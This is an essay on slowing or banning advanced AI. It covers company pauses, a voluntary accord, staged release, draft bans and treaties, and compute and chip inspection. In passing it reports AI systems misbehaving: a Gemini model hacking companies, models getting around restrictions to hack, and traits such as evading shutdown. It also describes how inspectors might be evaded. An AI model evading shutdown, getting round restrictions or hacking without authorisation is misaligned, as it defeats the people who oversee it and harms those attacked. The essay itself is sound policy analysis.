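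OpenAI had already paused some of its training by early September, so Senator Bernie Sanders's office was unfair to it in saying then that none of these companies had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later in September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later.

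Anthropic's latest delay is also short, at six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed the initial stage of training its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. The company is taking a real commercial risk, because six weeks is nearly as long as a typical lead. But the delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei says safety research could use.

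These pauses show that companies will sometimes give something up for safety. But each company decided when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. The public also depends on companies to admit when something has gone wrong. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

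Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Accord makes oversight more formal but leaves it voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also covers present-day models, because the administration now prefers "Super Intelligence" to "Artificial Intelligence" as the general term.

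According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire an independent auditor and have a committee of independent board members oversee the whole system. The Accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. A company could also follow every provision without slowing down.

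### Who would set the pace

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both slowing down.

The result changes if racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the company fears losing control of its own system. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted its rival to do the same, and embedded evaluators could provide that trust. If racing alone is worth 4, each company would still be tempted to cheat even though evaluators could expose it, so the agreement also needs penalties.

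US courts could treat such an agreement between companies as an illegal deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing exemptions offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei wants governments to help with this, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he describes political institutions as very slow, so he wants companies to begin voluntarily while lawmakers work on rules.

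The legal difficulty reflects a real danger, because if every company slows down equally, the leading company stays ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies and that only rich ones could afford to comply with the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

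Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," as thezvi quotes him. A law that covered only frontier models would leave small companies alone until they caught up. It could also reduce concentration by slowing the leaders while others closed the gap. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests a closer race makes companies less careful, so the law would have to bind newcomers as soon as they reached the frontier.

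The rules would also depend on independent inspectors with enough access to do their job. Companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, The American Conservative reports. That contract gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

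Checking whether China had slowed down would be harder. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from the outside like one where it is answering everyday questions.

The newspaper also describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The trailing country stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but a shortage of chips does not stop it. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could matter more than Amodei's essay suggests. He spends one sentence on it and three paragraphs on chips.

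### Releasing a model to defenders first

A developer can also slow the spread of a finished model by giving it to selected defenders first. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to around forty others that build or maintain important software.

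Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a web browser, and the browser's maker sends its users an update that fixes it. A school that installs the update is protected even if nobody there has ever used Mythos. Staged access can therefore protect many people while very few can use the dangerous tool. Mythos's developer has to act before rivals or open-weight developers reach the same capability.

In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own risk framework. Ordinary customers received a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers could use the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to relax the restrictions gradually.

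Staged access works poorly for defenders the developer does not know or trust. A hospital with its own patient-record software gains little from fixes to popular browsers, and a volunteer who maintains an obscure but widely used program may not be offered access. Even Hugging Face, a well-known company, had to use an open-weight model during the July attack. Old machines that nobody updates remain exposed even if a fix exists.

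Choosing which defenders get early access also gives a company power. A bank with early access can look for flaws in its own systems, but it could use the same access to find flaws in a competitor's. The developer decides who gets this advantage, unless a government makes that decision instead. Published criteria and places reserved for small organisations would make the choice fairer, though the developer would still hold the strongest version. Restricting customers also does not prevent an accident inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack.

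### Narrow tools instead of superintelligence

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but it does nothing else and makes no plans. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot that has no tools and only answers questions can discuss almost anything but has little autonomy. Aguirre uses the term "tool AI" for systems that don't combine high levels of all three, and he would let people keep building them.

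To stop companies from building the full combination, he would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 26 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, and limit how much computing power anyone can use to run a model. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of narrow or passive tools would face lighter rules.

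A country could share such tools generously. DeepMind has published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists anywhere can look them up for free. Sharing tools like this spreads much of the benefit of advanced AI without giving anyone a system that could run a ministry or command an army.

But the boundary is hard to maintain. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to software tools and repeatedly feeding the results back to it. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that economic pressure would push developers toward agents, because a system that can act is more useful than one that can only advise. The companies' agents of 2026 fit his prediction. Aguirre's plan therefore needs rules for how people use a model as well as how developers train it.

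Narrow tools can also be dangerous when people misuse them. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and doing so would take skill and materials. But the experiment shows that removing autonomy and generality does not prevent misuse. Narrow tools such as face-recognition systems can also be used to oppress people.

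Aguirre relies on more than this distinction. In September, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) called for a licence before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's waiting period would only slow. Aguirre's licences would make control of AI stricter but would also give licensing officials considerable power over the industry.

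### Defence without a central controller

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looks for ways to protect people without creating such officials. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he called his approach "d/acc", which can stand for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that do not require trust in a central authority.

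A government could guard against an engineered pandemic by monitoring every laboratory, biologist and chatbot conversation, but a later government could use that monitoring against its critics. Governments could instead pay for better air filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. Filters remove germs whether they came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or an animal, and they collect no information about the people in the room. Buterin applies the same reasoning to secure software, encryption and systems that let the public correct false claims online.

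Unlike most of the other proposals, this approach addresses both misuse and concentrated power. Funding is one obstacle. Someone who installs a filter in a café protects the customers and everyone they would have infected, but receives only a small part of the benefit, so private owners will tend to buy too few. Governments or charities would need to pay for many of these defences. Defenders would also have to prepare for each kind of attack in advance, and a superintelligence might invent one that nobody had considered.

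Buterin takes that last possibility seriously. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he first suggests making developers and users liable for harm. If that is not enough, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would be the same for all chips, so the bodies could not let one country continue while they stopped another.

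This design deals with an objection to most forms of pacing, that whoever enforces the slowdown can favour friends. But it creates other problems. Any one of the three bodies could threaten to shut down much of the world's AI, which hospitals or power companies might depend on by then. Chipmakers would also have to build in the mechanism before the emergency, and governments would have to stop anyone from making chips without it.

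### What can be shared

Proposals to share AI differ in what they would share. Each entry in the table is for a very capable model, assuming nothing else changes.

| What people share | Effect on loss of control | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Worse, because nobody can shut down or correct every copy. | Worse, because users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. | Better, because the developer cannot withdraw the model, though owners of many chips gain most. |
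| Access | Slightly worse, because more agents act in more places, though the developer can still stop them. | Somewhat worse, because more people can try to abuse the model, though the developer can close their accounts. | Slightly better, because more people can use the model, though only as long as the developer allows it. |
| Benefits | Little change, because sharing income or medicines does not alter how the model behaves. | Little change, because a payment or a medicine gives nobody use of the model. | Somewhat better if the law guarantees the share, because people keep an income when they lose their jobs. |
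| A say in decisions | Better if the public can stop a dangerous project, but worse if voters choose speed. | Slightly better, because the public can demand stronger safeguards, though criminals will ignore its decisions. | Much better if the decisions bind the owners, because they then need other people's consent. |

For a weak model, the dangers in the first row are small, and the gain in independence may well justify them. Anthropic, the most cautious of the large companies about open weights, has said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as quoted by Willison. The disagreement is about how capable models can become before developers should stop releasing their weights.

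Sharing the benefits gives people little control. Suppose a company promised to pay the public a fifth of its annual profits above $1 trillion. If it earned $3 trillion, it would pay out $400 billion, or about $50 for each person in the world. But a company that earned that much might be powerful enough to break its promise. People would be more secure if the law required the payments or if they owned part of the company.

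Giving people a say in decisions does the most to limit the owners' power without handing out a dangerous capability, but only if that say is binding. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model, then trained a model on the resulting rules. The experiment showed that ordinary people can help decide how a model behaves, but it gave them no power over whether Anthropic built the next one.

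The pacing proposals have the same gap. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Amodei's proposed law would at least let a government block a model, while OpenAI's plan gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered the public a vote on its next training run. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to immediately stop training new frontier models so that people can publicly discuss what to do next. He thinks industry leaders avoid that option because it would take power out of their hands, Common Dreams reports.

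## What the proposed bans say and whether they could be enforced

Supporters of a ban have begun to write the laws they want. Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025. In September 2026 lawmakers in the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to outlaw superintelligence. In November the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed an ordinance against it, the only one of these measures adopted so far. The ordinance's author says the city cannot enforce it yet.

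A ban works only if officials can recognise a forbidden system before anyone finishes building it, since they may be unable to shut down a superintelligence afterwards. They must also be able to catch anyone building one in secret, including in other countries.

### What the texts would forbid

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model, regardless of what the model can do. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring by inspectors, while smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

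The upper limit is low enough to rule out developing another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. The United States and China would run the agreement together at first. The two countries would attract others with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if that failed.

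The British bill grew out of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded. The version introduced in September may differ in places. The draft would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one intentionally. The Home Secretary would also regulate the steps that lead to superintelligence. Major suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were, how much each one used and, if they knew it, for what purpose. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, obtaining money, or developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. They could not build AI that does AI research largely on its own. These rules would also apply to the British government.

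The US bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy any that were still unreleased. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the threshold, so a university that downloaded it in 2024 apparently could not adapt it during the pause. A company might also be unable to retrain a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

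The permanent ban covers superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists several of these traits, including evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Owning or funding such a system would also be illegal.

Bloomington's ordinance applies to technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and of improving itself, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote it, says the city cannot enforce it yet because experts disagree about where that threshold lies. Before passing the ordinance, the council removed possible fines for users and a clause that would have required 95 percent of eligible voters to approve a repeal.

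| | MIRI's draft treaty | British draft bill | US bill | Bloomington ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden systems | New models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds people in most domains, could disempower humanity, or has a precursor trait | AI that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself |
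| Other restrictions | Smaller training runs, large groups of chips and some AI research | Computing power, four dangerous skills and automated AI research | A pause on models from 10²⁵ operations until safety rules exist | None on users |
| Heaviest penalties | Sanctions on states, and disruption of forbidden projects | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | 20 years in prison; for companies, dissolution and loss of assets | Fines of $2,500 a day |
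| Status | No state has adopted it | Introduced in September 2026 | In committee in both houses | Passed in November 2026 |

Under the British draft, a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could owe $5 billion, plus up to about $7 million for each day the violation continued. The court would normally also order the model destroyed. Bloomington's fines would come to $912,500 a year, which Rollo admits would not matter to OpenAI. He hopes hundreds of cities will copy the ordinance and force national lawmakers to take the subject seriously. He also thinks it could help people get court orders against AI companies. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, called the ordinance "well intentioned, but likely to accomplish virtually nothing" and would prefer the city to regulate things within its power, such as road cameras.

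The US bill has better prospects than it had in September. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. But unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. If it passes, President Trump could veto it, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds majority in each house. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

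A British law would have limited reach. It could stop Google DeepMind's work in London, but an American company that trained a superintelligence entirely in the United States would not break it. The draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings about it at least twice a year.

### Recognising a superintelligence in advance

The sponsors of the US bill, Sanders and Casar, have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The introduced bill required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

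The change matters for current models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in a test of professional tasks from chip design to law, so under the earlier wording a prosecutor could plausibly have argued that it matched people across a broad range of tasks. Showing that it exceeds them in most domains, as the later wording requires, would be harder. A court would still have to decide what a domain is and which people to compare the model with. The choice of people matters because a model may do better than the average adult at most mental tasks but worse than the best specialist at nearly all of them.

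Under the British draft, a program's legality depends on whether it could threaten the state, not on how its abilities compare with people's. This test is closer to what people fear about superintelligence. A program that could disable the army's communications and the police would be banned even if it were bad at mathematics, and one that solved every open problem in mathematics would be legal if it could not threaten the state.

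Proving that a system meets the British definition would be difficult, because nobody can safely test whether it could defeat the armed forces. Under the draft, the court therefore presumes that there was a substantial risk of creating a superintelligence if a developer's work has significantly improved one of the four dangerous skills. The prosecution must still show that the developer acted unreasonably in ignoring or accepting the risk, but it does not have to wait for a catastrophe.

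That solution could make useful work illegal. Suppose a London security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks without human help, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The draft treats any activity designed to significantly improve this skill as helping to develop superintelligence, and it does not accept good intentions as a defence. On a plain reading, the company's engineers could go to prison for life. Such a case might never be brought, but the engineers would have to rely on prosecutors' discretion.

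MIRI's researchers avoid these arguments by using a compute threshold, which an inspector can check without deciding what intelligence is. But the treaty would forbid many harmless models, and it would permit a dangerous one if someone found a way to train it below the threshold.

### Whether the US bill bans today's AI

Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that the US bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill defines a precursor trait as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A system with any one of these traits would be illegal, even if the company used it only internally.

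As evidence, Schlangen cites the sponsors' own warning when they introduced the bill that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. People could argue about whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that a system that automates research would be illegal regardless of speed.

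The ban on possession makes the problem larger. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself in July, and a model good enough for that may also be able to carry out an unauthorised attack. If it can, a hospital that keeps a copy for its security team would possess a banned system.

Supporters could answer that they want to stop some of today's AI. When the bill was introduced, Casar said it would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of people. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after making it safe. But developers do not know how to reliably remove a capability from a model, and the pause would seem to prevent them from retraining their largest models until the department was ready. The phrase "greatly accelerate" covers much more than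 AI research done without people. If the sponsors want to forbid only such research, they could write that into the bill.

Schlangen also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The British draft punishes recklessness too, but it explains at length what a court should consider. It also gives a defence to individuals who did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who improved a chip's cooling system could probably use that defence, but a chief executive who ignored a failed safety test could not.

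### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar later wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In an interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" to restrain RSI until people have better control of AI, and said it might even win Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

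The narrower ban has the advantage that lawmakers would not need to define superintelligence and companies could go on developing most products. It would also target recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to leave safety researchers with too little time. Amodei already wants to limit that process and Aguirre wants to halt it, so people who disagree about much else support some restriction on it.

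It is hard to decide how much help from AI a ban should allow. Suppose an AI system proposes fifty experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and ranks the results, and a researcher chooses two to continue. A law that banned only research with no human involvement would allow this. It would also allow most of the work behind the acceleration at Anthropic, where AI mainly assists people. A law against anything that greatly accelerates research might forbid the fifty experiments, but might also forbid the coding assistants that ordinary programmers use.

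ControlAI's draft has a more precise test. It bars developers from letting AI do a substantial part of AI research if the AI shapes the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. The researcher who chose two experiments might pass this test, but so might a manager who approved plans without reading them. The draft's clauses on hacking and the other dangerous skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on automated research has no such wording. Adding it would close this loophole.

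An inspector would still have to reconstruct who did what inside a company where people and AI agents edit the same code all day. Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid part of this problem because it would apply regardless of how people and AI agents divide the work. Either rule would eventually need to bind foreign competitors too, or Chinese companies could continue to automate their research.

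### Finding chips and checking their use

Enforcement is easier for very large training runs because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. If governments know where the chips are and what they are being used for, they have a good chance of noticing an illegal project.

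Scher and colleagues would start by locating existing chips. Owners would have to report them, and governments would compare the reports with sales records, electricity use and intelligence. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites. Factories would account for every new chip so that nobody could smuggle one to a secret data centre.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each one does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 of them do 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate they would reach 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval, in about two weeks, and the 10²⁴ limit in about four years. The rule would therefore stop a small group from training a forbidden model quickly,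 but the group could still do a good deal of unapproved work.

Someone evading a ban could hide many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 would cost about $50 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would take longer, because chips in different buildings exchange data slowly. Still, in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread across three continents. Scher and colleagues want to track the chips themselves because inspectors who looked only for huge buildings could miss a project like this.

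Inspectors would still need to find out whether the monitored chips were training a new model. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it held in memory. The developer would keep a record of the data, code and settings for every training run. Inspectors would repeat small parts of a run to check whether the recorded training produced the saved weights. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of cheating.

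Such a method requires chips that their owners cannot tamper with. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop these chips and, until they are ready, to give inspectors continuous physical access to the data centres. They admit that this access could leak sensitive information. A government that also uses a data centre for military planning would be especially reluctant to let a rival's inspectors in.

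Monitoring also becomes harder over time. More countries may learn to make advanced chips, and millions more chips may be in use before any treaty begins. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

### Watching researchers

Limits on chips do not stop people from finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade inspection. A new method for training large models on scattered home computers might do both.

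The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because an idea can fit in a notebook and work that makes a medical model more efficient may also make a dangerous one more efficient. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The restrictions on chips would also help, because researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works at large scale until they try it on many chips.

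The British draft gives insiders more specific reasons to come forward. Employees could report violations anonymously, and those who had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the violation would be immune from prosecution. A company that created something dangerous by accident could also report itself, provided it had taken the required precautions. Inspectors could test the company's models without letting the company watch, so it could not prepare a model to pass those particular tests.

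Governments have tried to control dangerous knowledge before. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Helping scientists find other work may be more effective than silencing them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Governments could make a similar offer to AI researchers, although matching their salaries would be expensive. Close surveillance of researchers would increase the fear that a ban leads to authoritarian government.

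### How a fixed limit weakens

Better methods allow developers to train an equally capable model with less computation. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years developers under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model that would have required 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP at the start. After three years, that is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if efficiency triples each year, and about 2.2 × 10²⁶ if it increases sixfold each year. By then developers could legally train models more capable than the ones the treaty was meant to prevent.

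A regulator could keep the permitted capability constant by lowering the limit. The table shows how far the limit would have to fall after three years, and how long 16 H100s would need to reach the new limit under the same assumptions as before.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Limit that would keep capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
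| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

Governments would therefore have to monitor smaller groups of chips as well as lower the limit, because at a threefold gain, a group small enough to escape monitoring could reach the new limit in two months. The rules would begin to affect ordinary universities, since a training run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP costs only about $50,000 at $2.50 an hour for each chip.

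The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Over three years, a fixed limit on computation could weaken by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to about 150.

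Future efficiency gains may also differ from past averages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the measured gain came from changes that help most in large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly. A treaty that kept every model small might therefore weaken less than the table suggests. But if AI doubled the pace of research into efficiency, each year would bring two years of gains, and a threefold annual gain would become ninefold. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow these gains, so the chip limits depend on those restrictions, which are the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

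Training computation is only one source of capability. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. They can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. MIRI's treaty would leave existing models available, so people could try all three methods with those models.

Scher and colleagues' proposal lets governments change the limits, and the US bill provides for an annual adjustment. Annual changes are sensible if efficiency grows threefold, but may be too slow if it grows ninefold. They also let companies ask each year for a higher limit, when keeping people equally safe would require a lower one.

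### What arms control shows

Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that both are difficult to make and take a great deal of equipment to produce.

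Inspectors have still missed secret programmes. They regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while the government was working on a bomb elsewhere, and they learned the extent of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also allowed five countries to keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the strongest countries to give up something they hope to have.

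The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, comes closer to a universal ban with inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The convention also allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country. No member did so in the first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation is politically risky and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. The surprise inspections in MIRI's treaty could also go unused.

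The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can secretly break a ban that has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the treaty took effect in 1975, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Whistleblowers can expose a programme that satellites miss, but Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

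Judging by these treaties, a ban on large training runs could greatly reduce the number of countries that attempt them. But a single violator would be a bigger problem than under these treaties, because other countries could not deter a rogue superintelligence as they can deter a government with a few secret bombs. A ban on superintelligence would need to be more reliable than any of these treaties has been, or at least last until researchers learned how to control such a system.

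Governments also found chemical and biological weapons easier to give up because many generals regarded them as unreliable. A superintelligence that generals expected to obey them would be harder to give up.

### When a state breaks the agreement

A state could break a ban secretly or withdraw from it openly. A secret project is more likely to escape detection if it is short. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a hidden project. A four-year project then has about a 24 percent chance of finishing unnoticed (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). If better training methods cut the work to one year, the chance rises to 70 percent. More efficient training would therefore make inspection less effective, even if the inspectors did their jobs equally well.

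A country might move faster by leaving the treaty openly. MIRI's treaty gathers chips into monitored facilities, where permitted models can still run. A country with 100,000 H100s in such a facility could expel the inspectors and repeat the largest Llama 3.1 training run in about nine days, if the chips worked at the same rate as before. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly eight months. Other governments would know about the expulsion immediately, but they might have only weeks or months to respond before the country trained a model more capable than those permitted.

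They could respond with sanctions, stop supplying chips or restart their own projects. Scher and colleagues would also allow governments to disrupt a forbidden project if necessary, but the threat of sabotage could start a war. All of these responses would be hard to use against the United States or China, the two countries that would run the agreement. If either left, the other would probably be unwilling to stay.

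Both governments would therefore need to believe that continued restraint served them better than a race. MIRI's researchers accept that their treaty would give up America's technological lead. That might make the treaty more attractive to Beijing than Amodei's plan to preserve the lead, but it would also make support harder to win in Washington. A smaller agreement to count chips and admit inspectors could test whether the two countries can cooperate before either has to give up much. It would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but without it neither government could reliably tell whether the other was keeping a later promise to stop.

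## Would a ban itself concentrate power?

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would need to know who owns advanced chips, what the owners do with them and what AI researchers are working on. They would also decide which projects break the law and when the ban should end. People who fear that a few companies will rule through AI can therefore object that a ban would give too much power to a few officials.

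The objection that a ban would concentrate power rests on four claims: enforcement requires surveillance, governments may exempt themselves, limits on new models protect the companies already ahead, and a treaty run by two countries could shut out the rest.

### How a ban could concentrate power

Surveillance of researchers would affect fairly few people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for the research their treaty would forbid. But inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so officials would decide which ways of developing AI were acceptable.

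Records of computing use could reveal much more about society. If a newspaper rents chips to search a million leaked government documents, a minister who can demand the supplier's customer records might learn of the investigation before the newspaper publishes anything.

If training methods kept improving, governments might eventually have to monitor people's homes. A home graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, roughly one three-hundredth of the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then in a little over five years a year of training on that card could match what 10²⁴ operations achieve today, ignoring its memory limits. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They want to restrict research partly to avoid the need for such monitoring.

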